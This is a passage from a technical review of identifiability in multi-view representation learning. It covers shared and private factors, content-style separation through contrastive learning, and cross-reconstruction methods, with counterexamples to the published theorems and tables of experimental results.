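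The argument so far rules out leakage but not coarsening. Invertibility is needed for that. Since a_1 does not depend on c_1, the matrix J of derivatives of (a_1, b_1) with respect to (g, c_1) has a block of zeros, and its determinant factorizes:

det J = det(∂a_1/∂g) · det(∂b_1/∂c_1).

The encoder and the mixing function are both invertible, so det J and det(∂a_1/∂g) are both nonzero. Roughly, encoding c_1 takes all the private coordinates, so they cannot also encode a dimension of g that the shared block omits.

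A nonzero determinant shows only that γ is invertible near each point. For example, suppose g is a single number, either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and c_k is between 0 and 1. An encoder could put a whitened |g| in the shared block and c_k in the private block, adding 10 to c_k whenever g is positive. The shared blocks agree and the encoder is invertible, but the shared block lacks the sign of g. If both signs are equally likely for every |g|, this encoder also satisfies the independence constraint. This problem cannot arise when g is one-dimensional and its range has no gaps, but a categorical factor, such as the language of a text, is likely to produce gaps.

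Lyu and colleagues also describe a version without decoders for researchers who want only the shared factor. It restricts a_k to values between 0 and 1 and maximizes the entropy of the shared block, which spreads the encodings evenly over that range. Contrastive learning does something similar by pushing the encodings of different samples apart.

### Private factors with more than one dimension

To recover c_1, the proof must also show that b_1 does not change with g. Lyu and colleagues argue that this follows from the independence of a_1 and b_1. The argument works if c_1 is a single number and the range of g has no gaps. Then b_1 is an increasing or decreasing function of c_1 for each value of g, and its distribution is the same for every g. Only one increasing function and one decreasing function turn the distribution of c_1 into that of b_1, and b_1 cannot switch between them as g varies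 smoothly.

The argument fails with two or more private dimensions. Let c_1 consist of two independent standard Gaussian variables, let g be a single number, and let b_1 = R(g)c_1, where R(g) rotates the plane by the angle g. For every value of g, b_1 is standard Gaussian, so it is independent of g. The encoder is invertible and satisfies every constraint, but b_1 is not a function of c_1 alone.

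A better penalty would not help. If we call R(g)c_1 the private factor and have the mixing function first undo the rotation, we get another smooth, invertible model that has the same independence between factors and generates the same data. As with a single view, we can extend the example to other continuous distributions by converting them to Gaussians and back. A private factor with several dimensions is therefore not block-identifiable under these assumptions, although the theorem states that it is.

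### What the experiments found

The main synthetic experiment has one private dimension per view, so it avoids this problem. The shared factor is a point near the unit circle, and the private factors are Gaussian in one view and Laplace-distributed in the other. Two small random networks mix them into 5,000 paired samples. Lyu and colleagues trained encoders with different combinations of the three terms and estimated the mutual information between each block and the true factors. The table gives averages over ten runs, with view 1 before the slash and view 2 after it.

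| Terms in the objective | Shared block and g | Shared block and c_k | Private block and c_k | Private block and g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 2.32 / 2.36 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.45 / 0.33 | 0.39 / 0.43 |
| Agreement, reconstruction | 2.37 / 2.38 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.55 / 0.33 | 0.31 / 0.43 |
| Agreement, independence | 2.32 / 2.33 | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.22 | 0.09 / 0.22 |
| All three | 2.43 / 2.39 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 1.22 / 0.85 | 0.04 / 0.11 |

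Agreement alone recovered the shared factor almost as well as the full objective. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because nothing in the agreement term makes the encoders invertible. Training could have ended in a trivial solution, but it did not. Training with all three terms recovered the private factors much better.

Stronger private factors made the shared factor harder to recover. As the private energy rose from 10 to 1,000 times the shared energy, the information about g in the shared block fell from 2.41 to 1.16 in view 1 and from 2.43 to 1.55 in view 2. Leakage stayed at or below 0.11. Lyu and colleagues call the decline graceful, but the theorem implies that it would not occur with unlimited data.

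Researchers also need to choose the weight on the independence penalty carefully. Raising it from 0.1 to 100 reduced the information about g in view 1's shared block from 2.41 to 0.80. It also increased the information about g in the private block from 0.02 to 0.75, the opposite of the penalty's intended effect. On real data, where the true factors are unknown, researchers have to choose this weight indirectly, for instance by accuracy on a labelled task.

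One experiment with real images paired randomly rotated handwritten digits with noisy ones. A linear classifier had an error rate of 13.40% on the raw pixels of the rotated view and 2.81% on that view's shared block. The error rate was 2.87% with deep CCA and 2.05% with Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method that also rewards correlated encodings. The test shows that the shared block retains the digit's identity, but it doesn't measure leakage. The noisy view also violates the invertibility assumption, since every pixel has its own noise.

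To test the private blocks, Lyu and colleagues used 8,784 images of cars per view, with low camera elevations in one view and high elevations in the other. The type of car was shared, and the direction it faced (its azimuth) was private. They combined the shared block of one image with the private block of another and decoded the result. With the independence penalty, the decoded images showed the first car facing in the second car's direction. Without the penalty, the private block could also change the car's type or the elevation. The researchers judged these results by eye and gave no score.

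The theory does not guarantee this success. Because all azimuths are equally common in the data, the private block would still be independent of car type even if an encoder measured azimuth from a different starting direction for each type. Swapping blocks would then turn cars to the wrong angle. The decoded cars faced the right way, so something about the networks or their training must have favored a common starting direction.

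### How much data the guarantee needs

Lyu and colleagues also bound the leakage from N paired samples. They measure leakage by the expected sum of the squared derivatives of the shared block with respect to the private factor. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most of the order

(D·ℜ_N + √(log(1/δ)/N) + ν²)^(2/3).

Here ℜ_N is the Rademacher complexity of the encoders, which measures how well they can fit random labels on N samples, and ν is an upper bound on how far the best available encoder is from an ideal one.

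The exponent 2/3 comes from estimating the derivative of a_1 with respect to c_1 by a finite difference. Let ε be the expression in parentheses, which bounds the average squared disagreement on new pairs up to a constant. Take two values of c_1 that are 2Δ apart, with the same g and c_2. Both values of a_1 must be close to the same a_2, so they are typically within about 2√ε of each other. Dividing their difference by 2Δ estimates the derivative with an error proportional to Δ², if the functions are smooth enough. The derivative is therefore at most of order √ε/Δ + Δ². The best choice of Δ balances these two terms, which bounds the derivative by order ε^(1/3) and its square by order ε^(2/3).

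For networks with bounded weights, ℜ_N shrinks like 1/√N. If ν is negligible, the bound then shrinks like N^(−1/3), so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as much data. If the networks can memorize any sample, ℜ_N does not shrink and the bound is useless.

The bound also assumes that the encoders are exactly invertible, which low reconstruction error on a finite sample cannot establish. It doesn't limit coarsening or errors in the private blocks. Karakasis and Saad nevertheless know of no result that comes closer to showing that neural encoders trained on finite samples find the shared factor. For ridge-regularized CCA, *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* proves convergence to the infinite-data solution, but its recovery guarantee requires particular latent distributions.

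### When the number of shared dimensions is unknown

Suppose topic and tone are shared and independent, but the researcher sets D = 1 and allows an extra private dimension in each view. The encoders can put topic in the shared blocks and tone in both private blocks, alongside c_k. All three terms are then as low as possible, because the shared blocks agree perfectly, the decoders can rebuild both views, and topic is independent of everything in the private blocks. But the researcher would wrongly conclude that tone is private to each model. As Karakasis and Saad point out, the independence penalty applies only within a view, and no term compares b_1 with b_2.

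One can check for this mistake after training. Because c_1 and c_2 are independent in the model, if b_1 and b_2 are statistically dependent in new samples, either a shared factor has ended up in the private blocks or the model is wrong.

Setting D too high can also go unnoticed. Suppose the only shared factor is a standard Gaussian variable g. Then g and (g² − 1)/√2 are uncorrelated, and both have mean 0 and variance 1. Each view determines both exactly, so two shared coordinates can agree perfectly even though there is only one shared dimension. In the noiseless linear case, by contrast, D is the number of canonical correlations equal to 1. Lyu and colleagues chose the dimensions for the digit images using a validation set. Identification without known dimensions comes up with unpaired data.

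### Individual sources from noisy views

Even when D is correct, the theorem identifies the shared factor only as a block. Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, had identified individual sources from nonlinear views under different assumptions. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023) notes that the 2019 model requires all latent components to be mutually independent, whereas the model of Lyu and colleagues requires independence only between groups of components.

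In the model of Gresele and colleagues, all the sources s_1, …, s_D are shared. Noise first alters each source separately, and an invertible function then mixes the noisy sources into a view. The noise is the only private factor. A classifier learns to distinguish real pairs of views from pairs whose views come from different samples. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, its log-odds equal log[p(x_1, x_2)/(p(x_1)p(x_2))], which is a sum of one term per source because the sources and their noise are independent. The researchers therefore restrict the classifier to the form

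Σ_i ψ_i(h_{1,i}(x_1), h_{2,i}(x_2)),

where h_1 and h_2 are invertible. If the views are "sufficiently distinct", each h_{k,i} must recover one noisy source up to an invertible function, and the numbering of the sources matches across views.

Sufficient distinctness requires the distribution of one view's noisy sources to change in enough different ways as the other view's noisy sources vary. Formally, for D sources, the first and second derivatives of each source's log conditional density together form a vector with 2D entries, and some 2D conditioning values must give linearly independent vectors. If one view is noiseless and the other has additive Gaussian noise of fixed variance, the second derivatives are constant, so the condition fails whenever there are two or more sources.

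If one view is noiseless, the method recovers the sources themselves from that view. If both are noisy, it recovers only noisy versions of the sources, though the error disappears as the noise in one view shrinks to zero. Gresele and colleagues also give conditions that determine each source up to scale and shift when there are infinitely many views and the noise is additive. One of these conditions, that the estimated noise does not depend on the sources, cannot be verified from the data.

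Some noise is necessary, however. If neither view had any, x_2 would be a function of x_1 and add no information, so the factors would be unidentifiable, as they are with a single nonlinear view. Two language models with fixed weights come close to this situation when each model's activations determine the sentence. Applying the method to them would require a source of randomness that affects topic and tone separately before either model mixes them.

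## Dependent factors: content, style and many overlapping views

Shared and private factors are rarely independent. In photographs, for example, shadows depend on the object's shape. Recovering the shared factor doesn't require independence, as von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) argue in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. But no method can recover the private factor without independence or something in its place.

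### Two versions of one image

Their setting is data augmentation, in which a program makes an altered copy of an image, for instance by cropping it or shifting its colors. The image and its copy are the two views, and the same mixing function generates both:

x = v(g, c) and x̃ = v(g, c̃).

Von Kügelgen and colleagues call g the *content*, which stays exactly the same, and c the *style*, which may change. For each pair, the augmentation picks a random subset of the style variables and redraws them. Style may depend on content, and the variables within each block may depend on one another.

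Style is not strictly private, because the old and new styles are usually correlated. Gács and Körner's definition counts only content as shared, since nothing else can be determined exactly from each view alone. Wyner's variable would also have to include part of the style to explain the correlation.

### Contrastive learning

The encoder f maps each image to D numbers between 0 and 1, where D is the number of content dimensions. Ideally, training would minimize

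E‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² − H(f(x)).

The first term rewards alignment between the two encodings. H is differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables. As in the decoder-free method of Lyu and colleagues, maximizing it spreads the encodings evenly, here over a D-dimensional cube.

Contrastive learning approximates this objective. From a batch of K pairs, the encoder computes a_i = f(x_i) and ã_i = f(x̃_i). The widely used InfoNCE loss for image i is

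−log [ exp(s(a_i, ã_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(s(a_i, ã_j)/τ) ],

where s is a measure of similarity and τ is a constant. A classifier would have the same loss if it had to pick out the altered copy of image i from K candidates. The numerator rewards alignment. If s is minus the squared distance, the denominator is large when many encodings lie near a_i, so it measures crowding. Penalizing crowding spreads the encodings out, much as the entropy term does. But the denominator measures crowding at a scale that τ fixes, so the match with entropy is only approximate, even for very large batches.

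### Why the encoder cannot keep style

The theorem has three main conditions:

- The mixing function v is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
- The joint density of content and style is positive almost everywhere, so every combination can occur.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and its new value can fall anywhere in some neighborhood of the old one.

If D is also known, the theorem states that every smooth encoder that minimizes the objective computes γ(g) for some invertible γ.

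The proof first shows that alignment forces invariance. The objective cannot fall below 0, because the alignment term is never negative and entropy on the cube is never positive. An encoder can reach 0 by inverting v, discarding the style, and replacing each content variable with its rank given the previous ones, as in Darmois's construction. Every minimizer therefore aligns perfectly, so if we write the encoder's output as h(g, c), then h(g, c) = h(g, c̃) for almost every pair.

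Suppose that h still depended on some style variable. Near some point, one of its outputs would then steadily rise or fall with that variable, so the output would differ between an old value just above that point and a new value just below it. It would still differ after slight changes to all the other variables, and therefore across a whole region of pairs. Because all these combinations can occur, the region has positive probability, and the differing outputs contradict invariance. Lyu and colleagues relied on independence at this step, but the argument only needs every combination to be possible, however unlikely.

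This rules out leakage. To rule out coarsening, the proof uses the fact that the encodings fill the cube evenly. If h flattened the content anywhere, the encodings would pile up there, so h must be invertible near each point. The proof then takes h to be invertible over its whole domain. This follows for one content dimension, where h must always increase or always decrease, but not for two or more.

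For example, the content could be a radius and an angle that runs from 0 to 3π, or one and a half turns. An encoder that plots the content as a point on a disc maps the angles θ and θ + 2π at the same radius to the same point. With a suitable distribution of radii and angles, the two overlapping half-turns have the same combined density as the half-turn between them, and the points cover the disc evenly. A smooth change of coordinates then spreads them evenly over a square. This encoder ignores style and reaches the minimum of the objective, but it merges pairs of different contents. The same construction works for two independent Gaussian content variables, which can first be converted to such a radius and angle. Therefore, contrary to the theorem, the objective alone does not guarantee block-identifiability when D is 2 or more. The extensions to separate modalities and many views use the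 same step.

### What the experiments recovered

Von Kügelgen and colleagues first simulated five content and five style variables. They measured how much of the variance in content and in style a regression on the encoding could predict (R²).

| Simulated data | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, all style variables change | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Independent, each style variable changes with probability 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
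| As above, with dependence within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| As above, with style also depending on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The encoder recovered the content almost perfectly, so training did not find a solution like the one on the disc. Even a perfect estimate of content would predict style that depends on it, so the 0.80 in the last row is not necessarily leakage. But in the third row content and style are independent, so the 0.37 must be leakage. According to the researchers, correlated content variables effectively fill fewer than five dimensions, and the encoder used the spare capacity for style, which raises entropy. Setting D too high also caused leakage, while setting it too low produced a lower-dimensional mixture of the content.

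For a more realistic test, they built Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered images of seven kinds of object under a colored spotlight. Some factors depend on others, so the hue of a hare, for example, tends to match its surroundings. They made pairs of images either by changing chosen factors directly or by altering the pixels, and trained encoders with eight outputs. The table gives classification accuracy for the kind of object, where guessing would score 0.14, and R² for the other factors.

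| How the views differ | Kind of object | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Spotlight hue | Background hue | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| New positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Color distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
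| Small crops and color distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

When the researchers changed factors directly, the encoders mostly discarded what had changed, as the theorem predicts, but they also discarded some content. When the positions changed, the three hues and the rotation stayed the same, yet the encoding contained nothing about the spotlight's hue and little about the rotation. This loss is coarsening, because eight outputs were enough to encode all of the unchanged factors.

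The effects of pixel changes were less predictable. With small crops alone, the encoder stored the background hue but not the object. When color distortion was added, hue was no longer useful for matching pairs, and accuracy in recognizing the object rose to 1.00. The crops therefore did contain enough information to recognize the object, and the encoder had apparently used hue because it was an easier cue.

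Von Kügelgen and colleagues write that combining crops with color distortion isolates the kind of object as the only content. Their results don't support this, because the encoding also predicted the spotlight's position with an R² of 0.93. That position is independent of the kind of object, so the encoding could not have predicted it from the kind of object alone.

### What dependence costs the private factor

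Suppose that g and c are single numbers and that c may depend on g. Then c + g is as good a private factor as c. We only need to replace the mixing function v with

v′(g, c′) = v(g, c′ − g).

If c′ = c + g, the new function subtracts g from c′ to recover c and produces the same view as before. It is still smooth and invertible, and every combination of g and c′ can still occur if g and c can take any real values. The new function also produces the same augmented view. In the simulation, for example, augmentation adds random noise to the style, and adding the same noise to c′ gives the same result. More generally, c′ can be any smooth function of g and c that is invertible in c for each g.

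Suppose the background's hue is shared and the hare's hue is private. The private factor could be the hare's hue itself, or the difference between its hue and the background's. The original pairs of images are equally consistent with both. The difference matters when someone swaps private factors between images. When the private factor is moved to an image with a different background, the hare keeps its color if the factor is its hue, but changes color if the factor is the difference between the hues.

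Independence removes this freedom. If c is independent of g, the covariance of c + g with g equals the variance of g, so c + g depends on g and is ruled out. For a private factor with one dimension, only functions of c alone remain, as in the theorem of Lyu and colleagues.

However, we cannot confirm from the data that independence was the right assumption, so it is a rule for deciding what to call private. Even if the true c depends on g, Darmois's construction lets us replace c with its rank among the values of c that occur with the same g. This rank is independent of g and, together with g, still determines c. If c is g plus noise, for example, a method that enforces independence will recover the noise rather than c. The same replacement works in each view when the private factors are independent given g. With invertible mixing, data that fit the conditional-independence model of Karakasis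 and Sidiropoulos therefore also fit the fully independent model of Lyu and colleagues.

*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces this rule with a geometric one, in a setting without paired samples. It requires small changes in content to move the observed data at right angles to small changes in style. This excludes c + g, because raising g while holding c + g fixed means lowering c by the same amount, which moves the view in the direction ∂v/∂g − ∂v/∂c. This direction is not at right angles to ∂v/∂c if ∂v/∂g is.

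When the angles are only approximately 90 degrees, the theorem still guarantees recovery of the content. Some content may enter the estimated style, but the amount shrinks to zero as the angles approach 90 degrees. The condition is hard to justify for neural activations, because rescaling a single neuron changes the angles.

### Images paired with text

An image and its caption need different mixing functions, and each contains details that the other lacks. In *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues model such pairs as

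x_1 = v_1(g, s, m_1) and x_2 = v_2(g, s̃, m_2).

Here s is style that may change between the modalities, and m_1 and m_2 are each specific to one modality. Style may depend on content, but m_1 and m_2 must be independent of everything else. Each modality has its own encoder. By the theorem, minimizing the disagreement between the two encodings minus their average entropy block-identifies g. An encoding of x_1 cannot depend on m_1, because m_1 can vary while x_2 and its encoding stay the same.

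The simulations agree with the theorem on leakage. R² was between 0.95 and 1.00 for content and 0.00 for the modality-specific factors.

The researchers also paired rendered images with short generated descriptions. Each pair shared the object's shape and its horizontal and vertical positions. Color was style, because the text used the nearest color name from a list picked at random from three. Rotation, spotlight position and background color appeared only in the images, and the choice among five phrasings affected only the text.

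Unless an encoder had fewer than three or four outputs, it captured the shared factors well. The encoders mostly discarded the image-specific factors, but a classifier could identify the phrasing from the text encoding with 48% to 80% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers attribute this leakage to phrasing being discrete, whereas the theorem assumes continuous factors.

Discrete content is a more likely cause. The dataset has seven shapes and three positions in each direction, so it has only 63 possible contents. An encoding that depended on content alone could take at most 63 values, and its differential entropy would be minus infinity. The objective therefore favors adding other information that spreads the encodings out, even if this makes alignment somewhat worse. Simulations in the same paper support this explanation. A substantial amount of style leaked into the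 encodings when the content was discrete and had few classes, but when only the style or modality-specific factors were discrete, the encodings predicted them no better than chance. The same problem could arise for any categorical shared factor.

### Many views that each contain some of the factors

Doctors may examine one patient with an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test, each reflecting only part of the patient's condition. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) study data of this kind in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*. There can be any number of views, and each is a smooth, invertible mixture of some subset of the factors. The factors may depend on one another as long as every combination can occur, so modality-specific factors no longer have to be independent of the rest.

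The shared factors now depend on which views we compare. For any set of views, the theorem uses one encoder per view and a loss that sums the disagreement between every pair of encoders and subtracts the entropy of each encoding. Minimizing this loss recovers, as a block, the factors that all the views in the set contain.

Suppose view 1 contains factors {1, 2, 3}, view 2 contains {1, 2, 4} and view 3 contains {1, 3, 4}, and each factor is a single number.

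| Views compared | Block recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | {1, 2} |
| 1 and 3 | {1, 3} |
| 2 and 3 | {1, 4} |
| All three | {1} |

We can isolate factor 1, up to an invertible function, either by comparing all three views at once or by treating the recovered blocks {1, 2} and {1, 3} as two new views and extracting what they share. Yao and colleagues prove that such intersections can always be recovered.

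Factor 2 appears only in the block {1, 2}. Knowing factor 1 does not help us separate factor 2, because we could replace factor 2 with the sum of the two factors. Both views that contain factor 2 also contain factor 1, so both mixing functions can undo the change. If factors 1 and 2 are independent, the sum is ruled out, and a further result by Yao and colleagues isolates factor 2. Their proof uses a theorem by Lyu and colleagues on private factors. That theorem fails for some private factors with several dimensions, but factor 2 has only one dimension.

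A better choice of views can make the independence assumption unnecessary. If we add a fourth view that contains factors 2 and 3, then views 1, 2 and 4 share only factor 2, so comparing them isolates it. In general, comparisons can isolate a factor if at least two views contain it and every other factor is missing from at least one of those views.

Comparing every subset of views separately would require a very large number of encoders, so Yao and colleagues also analyze a version with one encoder per view and binary switches that select the outputs for each comparison. The objective rewards turning on as many switches as possible while the selected outputs still agree across views, so in theory the researcher doesn't need to know how many factors each set of views shares. However, they call this optimization impractical, and in their experiments they either supply the block sizes or tune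 them.

When factors are dependent, one can check for leakage by comparing how well the learned encoding and the true shared factors predict the remaining factors. In a simulation with six dependent factors and four views, two factors were common to all the views. A linear regression on the true values of these two predicted the other four with R² between 0.32 and 0.71. The learned encoding predicted them about equally well, so it probably contained little beyond the two shared factors. This check requires the true factors, which are unavailable for a language model.

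In three-view experiments with Causal3DIdent, Yao and colleagues found coarsening like that in the earlier two-view experiments. When only positions changed, R² was 0.92 for the background hue, 0.32 for the object's hue and 0.00 for the spotlight's hue, although all three should have been content. They suspect this is partly because the image collection rarely contains an exact match for the desired factor values, so supposedly fixed content shifts slightly between views.

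### What the choice of pairs decides

All these theorems require smooth, invertible mixing, and the geometric condition of Timilsina and colleagues does not relax this requirement. Independent noise violates it, and pixel-level augmentation can too. In Causal3DIdent, for example, each color varies only in hue, but color distortion produces colors that vary in three dimensions, so the altered images contain variation that the original factors cannot describe.

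Content also depends on the augmentation, since it is whatever stays the same in every pair. Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that in medical images, a transformation that seems harmless might change a property that matters for diagnosis. A similar choice arises when comparing language models. The wording of a sentence can be shared if both models process that sentence, but if one processes a paraphrase, wording becomes style and only the meaning can remain as content.

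Contrastive learning can also recover factors that are never exactly the same in both views. Karakasis and Saad describe a theorem by Zimmermann and colleagues in which the first latent vector is uniformly distributed and the second is drawn from a distribution centered on the first, so no part of the vector has to stay fixed. With infinitely many other samples for comparison, contrastive learning recovers the whole vector. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) specifies that this recovery is up to an orthogonal transformation. Every changing variable in such data would count as style under the model of von Kügelgen and colleagues. Whether a trained encoder keeps a factor that is only correlated across views therefore depends on the encoder's capacity as well as on the pairs. In the image and text experiment, encoders with spare outputs also stored color.

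*Variance Fingerprints* (2026) relaxes the requirement of fixed content by letting each view draw its content from a distribution specific to the underlying image. Knowing only which views belong to the same image does not prevent a learned representation from mixing the content variables, even if they are conditionally independent. To separate them, the paper proposes designing augmentations that distinguish individual content factors.

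## Non-invertible mixing with dependent factors: recovering the shared factor alone

Invertible mixing preserves the whole private factor as well as the shared one, which is more than a researcher needs to recover only the shared factor. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos therefore don't try to recover the private factors and require only that each view determine g.

### What each view must preserve

The general model x_k = v_k(g, c_k) allows any number of views K. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos assume that the private factors c_k are conditionally independent given the shared factor g, and that each v_k is partially invertible, meaning that there is a function u_k with u_k(x_k) = g for every value of c_k.

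For example, let x_k = (g, |c_k|). The view loses the sign of c_k, so no encoder can recover the private factor, and the theorem of Lyu and colleagues does not apply. But an encoder can still recover g, because it is the first coordinate of x_k. The functions v_k don't have to be smooth either, and c_k may have more dimensions than the view.

Partial invertibility allows some kinds of noise. Pixel noise rules out smooth invertible mixing for the noisy handwritten digits, but one can usually still tell which digit an image shows. Noise is more of a problem when the shared factor is continuous. If x_k = g + c_k and c_k is Gaussian noise, no function of x_k equals g, so partial invertibility fails, because it requires some function of the view to be completely free of noise.

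Allowing c_k to depend on g does not fit any additional data distributions because, as with invertible mixing, Darmois's construction can replace each c_k with ranks that are independent of g without changing the data. The gain in Karakasis and Sidiropoulos's result comes from partial invertibility.

### The learning problem and the theorem

Each view has an encoder f_k with D outputs and a decoder w_k, which tries to rebuild the view from a consensus vector ĝ. The ideal problem is to

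minimize Σ_k E‖x_k − w_k(ĝ)‖²

subject to f_k(x_k) = ĝ for every k, E[ĝ] = 0 and E[ĝĝᵀ] = I.

Lyu and colleagues use reconstruction to encourage invertibility, so their ideal reconstruction error is zero. Here the error usually stays positive because ĝ is meant to exclude the private factors. The error can still help compare encodings on which all the views agree, since an encoding that retains more of g generally predicts the views better.

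The theorem has three conditions:

1. Every v_k is partially invertible.
2. For at least one view, the conditional mean E[x_k | g] changes with g.
3. The conditional means of all the views, stacked into one vector, are different for any two values of g.

Under the first two conditions, every solution has f_k(x_k) = γ(g) for some non-constant function γ. The third condition makes γ invertible, so g is block-identifiable. The second condition is redundant because the whitening constraint already excludes a constant ĝ, and because the third condition implies the second whenever g varies.

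The proof first rules out leakage from the private factors into the encoding. For a fixed value of g, f_1(x_1) can vary only with c_1, and f_2(x_2) only with c_2. Since c_1 and c_2 are independent given g, so are the two encodings. But the encodings are also equal, and a variable that always equals another variable independent of it must be constant, so g determines the encoding. Unlike the proof by von Kügelgen and colleagues, this argument does not require every combination of content and style to be possible, so the range of a private factor may depend on g.

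The reconstruction error then rules out coarsening. For any γ, the best decoder returns E[x_k | γ(g)]. Its error cannot be lower than that of E[x_k | g], which an invertible γ attains. Every optimal γ must therefore satisfy

E[x_k | γ(g)] = E[x_k | g] for every k.

If γ gave two different values of g the same encoding, every view would have the same conditional mean at both values, contradicting the third condition. Because this argument compares values of g directly and uses no derivatives, it excludes encoders that are invertible only near each point, such as one that keeps |g| and drops the sign. The earlier theorems did not exclude these encoders.

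### What squared error can miss

The third condition can fail even when every view determines g. Let g be a positive number and let x_k = c_k g, where c_k is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently in each view. Each view determines g because g = |x_k|. But E[x_k | g] = 0 for every g, so the best decoder always returns 0, whatever the encoders do, and the error for each view is E[g²]. An encoding that records only whether g is above or below its median therefore achieves the same minimum error as one that retains g completely.

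A method can also lose only part of the shared factor. Suppose topic changes the average activations of two models, while tone changes only how widely the activations spread around that average. The second condition holds because of topic, but the third fails, and the encoders can discard tone without penalty.

Karakasis and Sidiropoulos argue that a shared factor would leave every view's mean unchanged only under carefully arranged circumstances. But some ordinary measurements come close, such as a sound waveform, which swings symmetrically around zero at any volume, so its average depends little on how loud it is. One remedy is to have the decoders predict other functions of the views. In the random-sign example, the conditional mean of x_k² is g², which distinguishes all positive values of g.

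### Why each view is rebuilt from the others

In practice, a penalty replaces the agreement constraint, so training can sacrifice some agreement for better reconstruction. Whether this causes leakage depends on the decoders' inputs.

Deep canonically correlated autoencoders (DCCAE), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2015, rebuild each view from its own encoding. They maximize

(1 − λ) · correlation − λ · reconstruction error,

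where λ is the reconstruction weight. Wang and colleagues designed the method to produce useful features for later tasks, and its reconstruction term rewards storing whatever accounts for most of a view's variance.

The earlier example with a weak shared factor, x_k = (g + 3c_k, g − 3c_k), shows the problem. Each view has a total variance of 20. Knowing g leaves 18 of it unexplained, while knowing c_k leaves 2. The table compares the errors of two encoders with one output each, summed over both views.

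| What the encoders return | Correlation | Error from own encoding | Error from the other view's encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 1 | 36 | 36 |
| c_k | 0 | 4 | 40 |

With self-reconstruction, the objective is 1 − 37λ for g and −4λ for the private factors. The private factors score higher once λ exceeds 1/33, even though their correlation is zero. Rebuilding each view from the other view's encoding instead gives 1 − 37λ for g and −40λ for the private factors, so g scores higher for every λ between 0 and 1.

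Karakasis and Sidiropoulos use this *cross-reconstruction* for any number of views:

Q = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_k Σ_{j≠k} E‖x_k − w_k(f_j(x_j))‖².

Given g, view j contains no further information about view k. Because x_j also determines g, E[x_k | x_j] = E[x_k | g], so predicting view k from view j can work as well as predicting it from g. Storing the private factor c_j doesn't help predict any other view, but cross-reconstruction doesn't penalize it either, so the agreement term is still needed to remove it when an encoder has spare capacity.

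The trainable objective is to

minimize (1 − λ) Σ_k E‖f_k(x_k) − ĝ‖² + λQ,

with ĝ whitened as before. The theorem covers exact agreement rather than this penalized version, as Karakasis and Saad point out. But under the theorem's conditions, with unlimited data and flexible enough networks, the two problems have the same solutions for every λ strictly between 0 and 1. Encoders that compute a whitened, invertible function of g bring both terms to their lowest possible values at once. Any other minimizer must do the same, so it must also agree exactly. Self-reconstruction has no such property, because its two terms can favor different encoders.

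The method of Lyu and colleagues also reconstructs each view from its own encoding, but it provides a private block for the rest of the view. *Unsupervised discovery of the shared and private geometry in multi-view data* (2024) warns that private information can still leak into the shared block. If there are several independent private components, one may end up in the shared block and be missing from the private block. The two blocks are then independent, so the leak incurs no independence penalty, and removing the component would worsen the reconstruction. If the private block has room, moving the component there would fix the leak without worsening the reconstruction. The warning therefore applies when training gets stuck or the private block is too small, and it doesn't contradict the result for the ideal objective.

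### The training algorithm

Training alternates between updating the consensus and updating the networks. Let G be the matrix whose N rows are the current values of ĝ for the N training samples.

1. With the networks fixed, add the encoders' outputs for each sample and subtract the mean of each column. If the result has singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, set G = √N UVᵀ. This is the whitened matrix closest to the encodings.
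2. With G fixed, update the encoders and decoders by gradient descent on small batches for one pass through the data.

The first step takes on the order of ND² operations. The second needs neither private encoders nor the extra networks that Lyu and colleagues train against their encoders to measure dependence. On speech data, Karakasis and Sidiropoulos found their method more than three times as fast as Lyu and colleagues' method.

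### Results on synthetic data and digits

In the synthetic experiment, the shared factor is one of four classes, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Each view's private factor is a four-dimensional Gaussian vector whose covariance depends on the class, and the shared signal has about 1/63 of the private signal's power (18 dB less). Random neural networks turn these factors into two 64-dimensional views. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos trained each method on 3,000 samples from ten initializations, averaged each sample's two encodings, and grouped the averages into four clusters with k-means. The table gives the average share of samples assigned to the right class.

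| Method | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Lyu and colleagues, no independence penalty | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Correlated autoencoders | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Lyu and colleagues, with independence penalty | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

At a high reconstruction weight λ, the methods ranked in the order expected from the leakage argument. At a low λ, the first three scored nearly the same. Two methods without a reconstruction weight also did well. Linear CCA scored 0.92, and deep generalized CCA, which rewards only agreement, scored 0.97, so its training did not end in the trivial solutions that agreement alone permits. The main benefit of cross-reconstruction here was that its results depended less on λ. It would have added little accuracy if λ could be tuned.

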